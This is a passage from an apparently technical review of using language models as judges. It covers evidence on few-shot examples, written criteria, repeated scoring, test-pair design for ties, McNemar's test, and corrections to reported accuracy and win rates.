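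The change in agreement made little difference to the benchmark's results. HREF scored 33 models with each prompt, and the scores from its instructions without examples, or with the borrowed examples, correlated at 0.98 with those from the main prompt. Someone who only wants to rank a wide range of models may get nearly the same order without examples. Individual verdicts matter more when they become training data, or when two models are close.

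### More recent experiments

Results are much more mixed over a wider range of tasks. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 tasks, most of which asked for a grade or category, such as the coherence of a summary. They gave each judge one example for every possible label, using only those on which the human annotators agreed. On average, agreement rose by 0.8 points for Claude and 1.1 for Mixtral, but fell by 1.4 for Llama.

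Agreement changed far more on individual tasks than on average. Claude's agreement rose on 15 tasks, fell on 13 and stayed the same on one. Its agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, and without that task its average change would have been slightly negative. Agreement on whether summaries were consistent with their sources, which is close to a test of factual accuracy, fell for all three judges, from 84% to 75% for Claude, from 69% to 37% for Llama and from 69% to 12% for Mixtral.

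The 29 tasks included the non-adversarial pairs from LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark. With examples, Claude's agreement with human labels barely changed (85.1% to 84.7%), while Mixtral's fell from 77.2% to 71.8% and Llama's from 86.5% to 81.1%. There are only 100 of these pairs, so each of the larger drops amounts to about five verdicts. This is weak evidence that examples hurt, but it doesn't suggest that they helped.

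In the same study, examples left most of the disagreement in place on one medical task, where a nurse had labelled many cases "not medical" that the judges tended to label "non-serious". An example of each label raised Claude's agreement with the nurse from 5.6% to only 8.6%. Without the examples, a simple conversion fitted from Claude's labels to the nurse's raised agreement to 79.9%. For this task, fitting the conversion on one or two labelled cases per category was enough to improve agreement substantially.

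Converting a judge's labels like this can raise agreement just by turning almost every label into the most common one. That probably happened on the fluency task, where three quite different judges all went from below 5% to about 80%, since they would be unlikely to reach such similar scores otherwise. Conversion also doesn't help with a pairwise judge that prefers wrong answers with fabricated citations, because relabelling A, B and tie changes every A verdict in the same way, whether it was correct or mistaken.

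GPT-5.4, a newer judge, gained a little from an example, but only when it scored each response once. Lail and Markham (2026) tested it in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties subset. Each question has four responses, one of them correct. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and its result counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three.

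They added a "reference" to the prompt, meaning a response to another question together with its score. They tried a good response, a bad one, and one of each. They also tested references from a different category of question, and a one-sentence criterion in place of a reference. They then repeated the tests, averaging eight scores for each response.

| Addition to the prompt | One score | Average of eight scores |
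|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good reference | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad reference | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Reference from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

With one score per response, adding a reference raised agreement by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The bad reference did slightly better than the good one, perhaps because it is easier to see that a response beats a poor reference than that it matches a good one. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the order of the references may not be reliable. A reference from another category worked as well as a good one from the same category, which suggests that the examples helped set the scale but gave little information about the task. With eight scores per response, no reference made a clear difference.

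*Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) reports larger and steadier gains, but on a different kind of task. Its "judges" predicted labels for rows of data, such as flower measurements or medical records, and for the sentiment of short texts, but didn't compare or grade responses from other models. With 20 examples, the average score rose by about 3 to 4 points, from 0.483 to 0.523 for GPT-4o, from 0.412 to 0.443 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.486 to 0.515 for GPT-5 nano.

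### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the main comparisons. Changes are in percentage points of agreement with human or ground-truth labels.

| Study | Judge | Task | Examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Comparing chatbot answers | 3 | About 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, short prompt | PaLM 2 L | Comparing summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies | 2 | −0.4, −1.0, +2.7 |
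| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | Scoring maths answers | Up to 512 | Not measured |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Comparing responses to 11 kinds of instruction | 2 | +2.8 with the annotators' examples, +0.6 with borrowed ones |
| van den Burg and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 70B | 29 tasks, mostly grading | 1 per label | +0.8, +1.1, −1.4 |
| Lail and Markham | GPT-5.4 | Scoring four responses | 1 or 2 | +0.7 to +2.1 with one score, about 0 with eight |
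| Khomiakov and Frellsen | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano | Labelling data and texts | 20 | About +3 to +4 |

The findings conflict less when consistency is separated from correctness. The most encouraging early results, from MT-bench and the many-shot study, are about consistency. Examples can make a judge more consistent without bringing its verdicts closer to human ones.

Who wrote the verdicts in the examples probably matters too. GPT-4 wrote them for MT-bench, GPT-4o for the many-shot study and GPT-5.4 for the RewardBench references. In the last two, and in MT-bench when GPT-4 was the judge, the examples showed the judge its own earlier scores. Such examples can hold a judge to its existing standard, but they don't show where that standard differs from a human one. This would explain why they improved consistency, or single noisy scores, but little else. Some of the verdicts may also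 have been wrong, since GPT-5.4 did not score the correct response clearly highest for 28% of the questions.

Using human verdicts in the examples isn't enough to improve agreement either. People agreed on the labels of all the examples in the 29-task study, yet the average gain was close to zero. To help, an example has to give the judge information it couldn't infer from the instructions. A model can't infer from general knowledge how a particular dataset labels its rows, so examples are informative there. The HREF examples showed how HREF's annotators were supposed to weigh brevity. What counts as harmless also depends partly on policy, which may be why harmlessness was the only task on which PaLM 2 gained. What makes a good summary is closer to common knowledge. PaLM 2 also had little room to improve on summaries, because it already agreed with people 76.1% of the time without examples,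 and an earlier study had estimated that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs.

The nurse's labels fit this explanation poorly, since examples barely helped even though the labels were highly idiosyncratic. One example each of "not medical" and "non-serious" may not have shown where the boundary between them lay, especially if both were obvious cases. Two examples close to the boundary might have helped more, but the study didn't try that.

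Prompt length is another possible cause. Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that their longer prompts became too complex for the judges to follow. This fits the drop with eight examples in the RLAIF study, where the researchers had checked that every prompt was within the model's limit. But GPT-4o improved with 20 examples in one study and became more consistent with many more in another. The kind of example may explain the difference, since a row of data is much shorter than a Reddit post and two summaries. Length is therefore a plausible cause when an older or smaller judge gets worse with long examples, but it can't explain why one short reference helped GPT-5.4 so little.

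The effect of the judge's strength is less clear. Among the models labelling data, GPT-4o gained about 4 points from 20 examples, and the weaker GPT-4o mini gained about 3. Among the judges on the 29 tasks, Mixtral was the weakest and its changes varied the most, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points, compared with 7.2 for Claude and 8.5 for Llama. So examples may influence a weak judge more, for better or worse, without helping it more on average. Switching to a stronger judge may help more than adding examples, since GPT-4o scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o mini when both had 20 examples.

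There is less evidence on judges that reason before they answer. In the RLAIF study, asking for written reasoning slightly raised agreement on summaries, but adding two examples to that prompt lowered agreement on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The judge in that study, PaLM 2, reasoned only because the prompt told it to, whereas many current models are trained extensively to reason. Lail and Markham used GPT-5.4 with that kind of reasoning turned off. A judge that already checks the facts at length may benefit less from an example that prompts it to do so, but these experiments can't confirm that.

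### An example or a one-sentence criterion

On RewardBench 2, adding one sentence to the judge's prompt improved the judge's results more than any reference did. The standard prompt lists generic qualities, much like the MT-bench prompt. Lail and Markham added a sentence suited to the category of question. They instructed the judge to check for correct information and unsupported claims in the factual category, and to check every explicit constraint in the precise instructions category. They fixed the wording before collecting any results, so they couldn't tune it to the test.

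The criterion added 3.0 points with one score per response and 2.1 with eight. It also cost less than a reference. Eight scores cost 5.0 times as much as one score with the standard prompt, 5.3 times with the criterion and 5.6 times with a bad reference. The criterion and a bad reference together gave 82.6%, compared with 83.6% for the criterion alone.

The benefit varied by category and by judge, though. For GPT-5.4 with one score, accuracy rose most in maths, from 61.2% to 73.2%, and next most in safety, from 87.3% to 90.6%. Accuracy on factual questions rose only from 76.4% to 77.9%, and on precise instructions it fell from 34.0% to 32.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the same sentences lowered accuracy on maths from 75.3% to 68.1% and raised it on precise instructions from 38.1% to 44.5%. Maths and precise instructions each had fewer than 200 questions, so some of this is noise.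 Still, a criterion that works for one judge needs checking before it is used with another.

Other studies also support trying written instructions first, with some exceptions. On the RLAIF summaries, replacing the short prompt with the detailed one raised agreement by 1.3 points, while adding two examples to the short prompt lowered it by 0.4. On harmlessness, the two examples helped more, raising agreement by 2.7 points compared with 0.7 for the detailed prompt. The warning about fabricated citations that Yin and colleagues tested raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points, far more than any average gain from examples in the table above. That warning described a specific bias, and the test pairs were built to provoke it, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary pairs.

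The money spent on examples could instead pay for scoring each response several times and averaging the scores. The three MT-bench examples made each call four times as expensive. On RewardBench 2, averaging four scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 79.4%. The provider charges for the prompt only once, so four scores should cost about 2.7 times as much as one, based on the costs of one and eight. Much of the accuracy gain came from having fewer ties, which this benchmark counts as errors. With the standard prompt, the tie rate fell from 20.4% with one score to 4.5% with eight. The gain would probably be smaller in an evaluation where a tie can be the right verdict.

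Averaging has a more basic limit as well. Suppose a judge's score for a response is

s = q + b + e

where q is the score the response deserves, b is a consistent bias, such as extra credit for citations, and e is random noise that differs from call to call. If the noise is independent, averaging eight scores cuts its standard deviation to 1/√8, or about 35%, of what it was. The bias b is the same in every call, so it stays in the average. A judge that always gives two extra points for invented citations will still give them after eight calls.

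Examples that teach the judge to put accuracy before polish are meant to reduce b, so the result with eight scores, where most of the noise is gone, is more relevant to them. The references added nothing there, but they were a poor test of such examples. Each was a random response with a score from the judge itself and no explanation of what was wrong with it. A contrast pair with a human verdict and a stated reason carries much more information.

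### How many examples to use

Where examples help, most of the gain seems to come from the first few. In the study of data labelling, GPT-4o gained 2.6 points from the first five examples, 0.5 from the next five and 0.9 from the last ten, or about half a point per example at the start and a tenth of a point later. Across the three models, the first five examples accounted for roughly 60% to 75% of the total gain.

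Studies of judges that compare or grade responses give even less reason to use many examples. Going from one example to two changed agreement by at most half a point in the RLAIF prompts without reasoning, and using eight lowered agreement substantially on summaries. On RewardBench 2, two references were no better than one. One study found that hundreds of examples made GPT-4o more consistent, but it didn't measure accuracy.

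A single example is risky because results can depend heavily on which one the evaluator picks. In the label-balance study, the differences between prompts shrank when they contained four examples. One example also can't show both sides of a boundary. A pairwise judge that can answer A, B or tie needs at least three examples to show every verdict, and a fourth to distinguish ties where both responses are right from ties where both are wrong. The six-example set for A, B and tie is therefore near the upper end of what this evidence supports as a starting point, and three or four well-chosen examples may do as well.

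Cost rises almost in proportion. If the instructions take I tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), each pair with its question takes L, and the n examples are as long as the pairs, the prompt is

(I + (n + 1)L) / (I + L)

times as long as it would be without examples. When the instructions are short compared with the pairs, this is close to n + 1. Three examples then make the prompt nearly four times as long, six make it nearly seven times as long, and twenty nearly twenty-one. Short examples avoid most of this. The Berlin Wall and 17 × 23 examples are a few lines each, so they add little to a prompt in which the responses to be judged run to several paragraphs.

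An evaluator can start with three or four examples that cover mistakes the judge still makes when given only a written rule. If these examples don't improve agreement with human labels on separate pairs, adding more is unlikely to help.

### Accuracy over polish and both-wrong ties

None of these experiments isolates the effect of examples that teach a judge to put accuracy before polish, or the effect of adding a both-wrong tie to the prompt.

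The closest evidence on whether examples help judges favor accuracy over polish is still the LLMBar test by Zeng and colleagues. Examples made no significant difference there, although some did not illustrate that preference clearly. On RewardBench 2, the bad reference raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on factual questions from 76.4% to 78.9% with one score per response, which is slightly encouraging, but the margin of error is nearly 4 points. With eight scores per response, accuracy was 86.7% with or without the reference.

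For both-wrong pairs, the closest case is HREF's example about the average of five numbers, but it teaches the judge to pick the closer answer instead of calling a tie. The judge agreed with people more often when the prompt contained this example and the one about the rifle, but the study didn't test the two separately. HREF's appendix also includes a pair in which the user wants a synonym for the first verb in "I love surfing". According to its explanation, neither response is correct and the two are very similar, which would be good grounds for a tie, but there is no separate result for this pair either. MT-bench's three-example prompt included a tie, but the published results don't show how often the judge called ties or whether it called them on the right pairs.

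The evidence for including an example like 17 × 23 is therefore indirect. Judges often call few ties, polished writing can sway them, and examples can change how readily they give a verdict. An evaluator has to measure whether that particular example makes a judge call ties on the right pairs.

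## Testing an example set before using it

The effect of examples varies so much between judges and tasks that an evaluator can't tell from published averages whether a particular set will help. The evaluator has to test the set on separate pairs and check the results for each kind of pair, because a tie example that improves the judge's verdicts on one kind may worsen them on another.

### Four kinds of test pair

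A tie example is meant to change some verdicts and leave others the same, so the test set should include response pairs of both kinds. The table gives an invented pair of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Question and responses | Right verdict | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right and one wrong, with the polish on the wrong one | How many legs does a spider have? "8" or "**Six legs**", with a made-up citation | The first | Choosing polish over accuracy |
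| Both wrong | What is the chemical symbol for gold? "Gd" or "**Ag**, as every chemist knows" | Tie | Picking a winner by style |
| Both right | Name a month with 31 days. "March" or "July" | Tie | Finding a difference where there is none |
| Same final answer, real difference in quality | Is 91 a prime number? "No, because 91 = 7 × 13" or "No. Mathematicians agree that 91 is not prime [1]" | The first | Calling a tie too readily |

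These pairs are short so that they fit in a table, but a real test should use responses from the models the judge will assess. An evaluator can easily collect both-wrong pairs by keeping two different wrong answers to a question with a known answer. If the rule lets a much less harmful error win, a few of these pairs should have a winner, and the evaluator should count them separately. In a few right-and-wrong pairs, the right answer should be the more polished one, since a judge could otherwise pass by always choosing the plainer answer.

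Before anyone labels the fourth kind, the evaluator has to decide whether a correct answer with a reason beats a correct answer without one, because the four-step rule doesn't specify this. If it should win, the rule needs a line for that before the step on style. Without that line, a judge that calls the 91 pair a tie is following its instructions, and the test would wrongly count the verdict as an error.

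Two people should then label every pair without knowing which response the pair's author thinks is better. Pairs they label differently don't belong in the main test but can form a separate group.

The rule against reusing worked examples as test items also applies to any pairs the evaluator used while writing the prompt. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a split of 642 judgments for development and 4,530 for the final test, with no source question in both. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those items. An evaluator who does that needs new pairs for the final test.

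### Four prompts, two orders and several draws

If you test only the finished prompt against the old one, you can't tell which part of the new prompt made the difference. Testing four prompts can separate the effects of the parts, if all four allow the tie verdict.

| Prompt | Added to the usual instructions | Compared with the row above, it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing | |
| Written rule | The order of priorities and when to call a tie | The effect of the rule |
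| Examples without ties | The rule and six examples with a winner | The effect of examples |
| Examples with ties | The rule, four examples with a winner and two ties | The effect of showing ties |

The last two prompts have the same number of examples because, if the evaluator only added two ties to four wins, any change in the results could come from the longer prompt.

The judge should see each pair in both orders, and a pair should count as correct only if both verdicts are right. Some evaluators turn contradictory verdicts into a tie, which would spoil this test. On a pair where both responses are wrong, a judge that picks the first response both times would get credit for a correct tie without having noticed either error. When Soumik turned contradictory verdicts into ties in one of his methods, the number of ties from Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 pairs rose from 12 to 54.

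Results also depend on which examples the evaluator uses, so the two prompts with examples should each have about four versions. If the examples are handwritten, the evaluator writes four sets to the same plan, with the same mix of verdicts. Adding the two prompts without examples makes ten versions, and testing them on 200 pairs in both orders takes 4,000 calls. An evaluator who can't run that many calls can try one version of each prompt first, then test more versions of the most promising prompt.

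Verdicts can change even when the prompt stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. At a rate of 5%, about ten of 200 verdicts could change without any change to the prompt. Running one of the prompts twice shows how often this happens with the judge being used.

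### Comparing verdicts on the same pairs

Every prompt judges the same pairs, so the useful information is in the pairs where two prompts give different results. McNemar's test uses only those. Let b be the number of pairs that the old prompt got right and the new one got wrong, and c the number that changed in the other direction. If the new prompt made no real difference, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

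(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For small numbers, an exact version asks how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares ways of detecting AI-written reviews, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 results differ. Arawjo's simulations favour a slightly less cautious variant, called mid-p, for small samples.

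Using the same pairs also saves labelling. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, in 40 model comparisons, a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as a formula for two separate samples would require.

One of Soumik's results shows how the test works and what it can miss. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 400 MT-bench pairs with a basic prompt and again with one that required step-by-step analysis. With the second prompt, 62 wrong verdicts became correct and 33 correct ones became wrong, so the statistic is (29 − 1)² / 95 = 8.25, which is clearly significant. Agreement with people rose by 7 points. But people had called 97 of the pairs ties. Claude called 98 ties with the basic prompt and only 14 with the second, so with the second prompt it got at most 14 of the 97 human ties right.

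Each group needs its own comparison, and the test can miss a real loss in a small group. If b + c is 5 and all five changes are losses, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, so it takes at least six losses to reach significance. Suppose a new prompt truly spoils 10% of verdicts in a group and repairs none. With 40 pairs, the test would detect this only 21% of the time, compared with 94% with 100 pairs. It would detect a 20% loss 84% of the time with 40 pairs. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 45 paired scenarios, includes a table of the smallest differences its test can detect, which is a good habit for any test of this size. A non-significant loss in a small group doesn't show that the prompt is safe, so it is a reason to label more pairs.

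When an evaluator tries four versions of the examples on the same 200 pairs, it is better to test each version separately and report the range than to pool the results as if there were 800 pairs. Pooling would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the pairs are repeated. The evaluator should also choose the main comparison beforehand, because with four prompts and four groups some differences will look significant by chance.

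### TraceJudgeBench

The most complete template for testing an example set is TraceJudgeBench. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) introduced it to test what happens when a prompt tells a judge to ignore citations. The benchmark varied the instructions but included no worked examples and no pairs in which both responses were wrong. Its main judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

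Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, where an answer has to combine facts from more than one article, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports. In each pair, one response is plain and the other has source titles, citation markers or similar features. There are four main kinds:

- **Same content:** 400 pairs in which the citations add nothing new, plus 1,000 more natural pairs with matching final answers.
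- **One right and one wrong:** 150 pairs, most simply with the citations on the wrong answer. The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the cited answer was right.
- **Moderate difference in quality:** 150 pairs with the same correct answer, in which the cited response leaves out a necessary step.
- **Slight difference in quality:** 100 pairs with the same answer and evidence, in which the plain response is a little more specific.

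In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both responses answer Coahuila, Mexico, and give evidence about a group called the Mascogos. Only the plain response explains how the Mascogos are connected to the Black Seminoles.

Two graduate students labelled 400 of the pairs without knowing which response the researchers expected to win. They agreed on all 100 moderate HotpotQA pairs, calling the plain response better in 91. The researchers had written the 100 slight pairs to contain a better response, but both students preferred the plain response in only one of them, and at least one student called a tie in 96. A test set labelled with its author's intended winners would have counted nearly all of those reasonable ties as errors.

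The judges received five instructions of increasing strength. The table shows how often each judge chose the better response on the moderate HotpotQA pairs, in both orders. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response overall | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer a response merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
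| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, then use completeness of support to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct, even if one has better support | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The instructions removed the bias they targeted. On the slight pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the worse but cited response 50.5% of the time with the plainest instruction, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. "Worse" here refers to how the researchers built the pairs; people mostly saw no difference. All three rates fell to 0% with the second instruction, the mildest warning. Stronger instructions could not lower the rates further, but they made the judges call ties on more and more pairs with real quality differences.

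The last row is the least informative, despite looking dramatic, because the instruction required judges to call those ties. The row above it matters more because Claude and DeepSeek often called ties even though that row's instruction explicitly allowed better support to break them. Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people had called a tie on only about five of those 42. The published rates also imply that 27 of the 42 were ties in only one order, so a test with a single order could have missed them.

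A test with only right-and-wrong pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because accuracy on those pairs stayed at 93% or higher, as Zhao and colleagues report. The loss also appeared in the 50 moderate FinQA pairs, though not for every judge. With the fourth instruction, DeepSeek chose the better response only 46% of the time, while Claude still did so 94% of the time.

#### Three meanings of a tie

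Zhao and colleagues conclude that the total number of ties says little about a judge, because a tie can mean three different things:

- If the responses have the same content, a tie is correct.
- If people can't agree on a winner or mostly see no difference, a tie is a reasonable expression of uncertainty.
- If people agree that one response is better, a tie means that the judge has lost a real distinction.

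On both-wrong pairs, a tie can also mean that the judge missed both errors.

#### The two-step remedy

Zhao and colleagues also tested a method that removes the citations before the judge compares the responses. In the first call, a model turns both responses into records with fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning, and any missing support, unsupported claims or remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, citation markers and formatting. In the second call, the judge compares only the records.

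With this method, the three main judges chose the better response on 97% to 100% of the moderate HotpotQA pairs and never chose the worse one. An earlier version kept only what mattered for correctness, so it could still lose the differences in support. The improvement therefore depends on both what the records keep and what they remove.

The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The first call also does part of the judging, since it has to detect when support is missing, and the experiment can't separate its contribution from the second call's. On moderate pairs, the plainest instruction did just as well in one call. The two-step method is therefore most useful when a judge has a strong bias towards citations and the evaluator needs to distinguish fairly small differences in quality.

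Tie examples may cause the same loss as strict instructions, because both can move a judge's threshold. TraceJudgeBench doesn't prove that they do, so an evaluator who adds tie examples should check for the loss.

### An invented result with 200 pairs

Suppose an evaluator compares two sets of six examples, one in which every example has a winner and one that includes two ties. The test set has 80 pairs with one right and one wrong response, and 40 pairs of each of the other kinds. The figures in the table are invented.

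| Kind of pair | Pairs | Correct without tie examples | Correct with tie examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right and one wrong | 80 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Both right | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 6 | 30 | +60 points |
| Real difference in quality | 40 | 36 | 26 | −25 points |
| All | 200 | 144 (72%) | 158 (79%) | +7 points |

Correct ties on both-wrong pairs rise from 6 to 30. On quality-gap pairs, false ties rise from 4 to 14, and the judge picks the better response in the rest. The other 120 verdicts don't change. Overall, 24 verdicts improve and 10 get worse, so accuracy rises by 7 points. McNemar's test gives (14 − 1)² / 34 = 4.97, which is significant. The bottom row alone supports adopting the new examples, but it combines the gain on both-wrong pairs with the loss on quality-gap pairs.

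But the judge now misses a quarter of the quality differences it used to detect. All ten changes in that group are losses, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A statistic that measures only ties would hide the problem too, because specific agreement for ties rises from 0.60 to 0.78 if all the judge's errors on the right-and-wrong pairs come from picking the wrong response as the winner.

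Whether the new examples are worth using depends on the mix of pairs in the real evaluation. The test set has equal numbers of both-wrong and quality-gap pairs, but real data may not. If 5% of real pairs are both wrong and 40% have a quality gap, the expected change in overall accuracy is 0.05 × 60 − 0.40 × 25 = −7 points. The examples lower overall accuracy once quality-gap pairs are more than 2.4 times as common as both-wrong pairs, which is quite plausible when strong models answer easy questions.

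An example set may improve the judge's total score but make it unacceptably worse on one group of questions. A developer comparing two versions of a good model needs the judge to detect small improvements, and may care little about questions that both versions get wrong. The evaluator should decide before the test how much worse the judge can get on each group.

A sensible next step here would be to replace one of the wins with an example like the 91 pair, in which both answers are correct and the one with better support wins. This would show the judge when not to call a tie. The revised set would then need to be tested on new pairs.

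### Correcting a reported accuracy

Even a judge that passes the test will make some errors, and these can distort the accuracy it reports for a model. Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an old formula from disease screening to correct for them. It applies when a judge marks each response correct or incorrect:

corrected accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

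Here p is the share of all responses that the judge marks correct, q₀ is the share of truly incorrect responses that it marks incorrect, and q₁ is the share of truly correct responses that it marks correct. The evaluator estimates q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled responses.

If p = 0.70, q₀ = 0.70 and q₁ = 0.95, the corrected accuracy is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. If 615 of 1,000 responses are correct, the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones (about 584) and wrongly accepts 30% of the other 385 (about 116). It therefore accepts 700 responses, although only 615 are correct.

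A judge with these error rates overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 86% and understates it when the true figure is above that. It also shrinks the differences between models, so two models with true accuracies of 60% and 70% would appear only 6.5 points apart.

The correction makes the result less precise, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates too. With 1,000 judged responses, and human labels on 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 70% for the example above. Judging more responses narrows the interval only a little unless people also label more. The formula also requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, so the judge must do better than chance. When the sum is slightly above 1, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates have large effects on the result.

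The error rates apply only to the prompt they were measured with, so the evaluator has to measure them again after changing the examples. In the label-balance experiment of Ahmad and colleagues, yes-heavy examples inflated the acceptance rate on NExT-QA. Correcting that rate with the error rates from their two balanced sets gives impossible accuracies of 237% and 159%. A smaller change in the prompt could produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable.

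A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to difficult biology questions. Its q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than chance, for those from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result that favoured the wrong one. Anyone comparing two models should therefore label responses from both and calculate q₀ and q₁ for each.

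The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent. Tests on its uncorrected verdicts still found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo recommends a different correction, prediction-powered inference, which uses the human-labelled items to estimate and remove the judge's average error. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method worked better than the formula above when the judge was poor. The method needs human labels for each system in the comparison, and Arawjo suggests at least 30 per system.

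The formula works for any verdict with two outcomes, such as "tie" and "not a tie". To handle A, B and tie together, the evaluator would need to know, for each true verdict, how often the judge returns each of the other two.

### When to repeat the test

A new judge model is the clearest reason to test again. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 and examined five upgrades from an older model to a newer one. Scoring strictness changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would look like a steep decline if a school switched judges between two years. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. One of the 12 models was withdrawn during the study.

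Repeating the full test every month would be expensive, but a small fixed set can catch large changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new models was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. A verdict of A, B or tie carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so a pairwise check will probably need more than 20 pairs. It should include all four kinds of pair, with extra pairs near the boundary between a tie and a win, where a change is most likely to show.

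Test pairs also stop representing what the judge sees when the responses change, for example if the evaluation moves from short factual answers to long reports, or a new model starts adding citations to everything. The biology results show that a judge can be much worse at assessing one model's answers than another's, even on the same questions. The evaluator should therefore add some of the new responses to the test set and label them.

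The third reason is a change to the rubric, even one that seems to affect only the wording. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese but changed considerably for a set of English essays. In a similar check on FinQA pairs in TraceJudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% across rewordings that kept the meaning. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched made every verdict a tie.

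## Counting ties in win rates, rankings and training data

An evaluator has to decide how to count a judge's ties. If a judge compares two models, X and Y, on 100 questions, and X gets 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, X's win rate depends on that decision.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Dropped | 40 / 70 | 57.1% |
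| Forced, and 24 go to X because it is more polished | (40 + 24) / 100 | 64% |
| Forced, and 24 go to Y because it is more polished | (40 + 6) / 100 | 46% |

Dropping the ties gives a higher win rate than counting each as half a win, but the evidence that X is better is no stronger. McNemar's test uses only the questions with a winner, so the statistic is (10 − 1)² / 70 = 1.16 either way, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. If the judge is forced to choose and gives X 24 of the 30 ties, the statistic rises to (28 − 1)² / 100 = 7.29, and X looks clearly better because of its style. If Y is the more polished model and gets those 24 ties instead, it overtakes X. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate the win rate either way, but they can't recover the ties if the judge had to pick a winner.

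In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) compared ways of counting ties on pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. The margin is the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. For a pair closer than 90% of the others, the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties as half-wins, and 9.3 with every tie counted against the same model. Lee estimated that detecting these margins would take 186, 300 and 385 judgments, respectively, but this assumes that half-wins are as noisy as full wins. Counting ties as half-wins actually shrinks the margin and the noise by the same proportion, so it needs about as many comparisons as dropping ties.

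### Declared ties and conflicting verdicts

Some evaluators never let the judge declare a tie. They ask it to pick a winner twice, swapping the order of the responses, and record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Such a tie shows that the judge was inconsistent, not that it found the responses equally good.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models judge which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and counted a tie when two verdicts on the same pair disagreed. Human assessors had graded one passage higher in every pair, so a tie was never the right answer, but the tie rate ranged from 24% to over 45%. When the two verdicts agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

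The researchers found that, in about three-quarters of the conflicting pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders. A judge that found the passages equally relevant should have been unsure, which suggests that the researchers are wrong to interpret a conflict as the model treating the passages as equally relevant.

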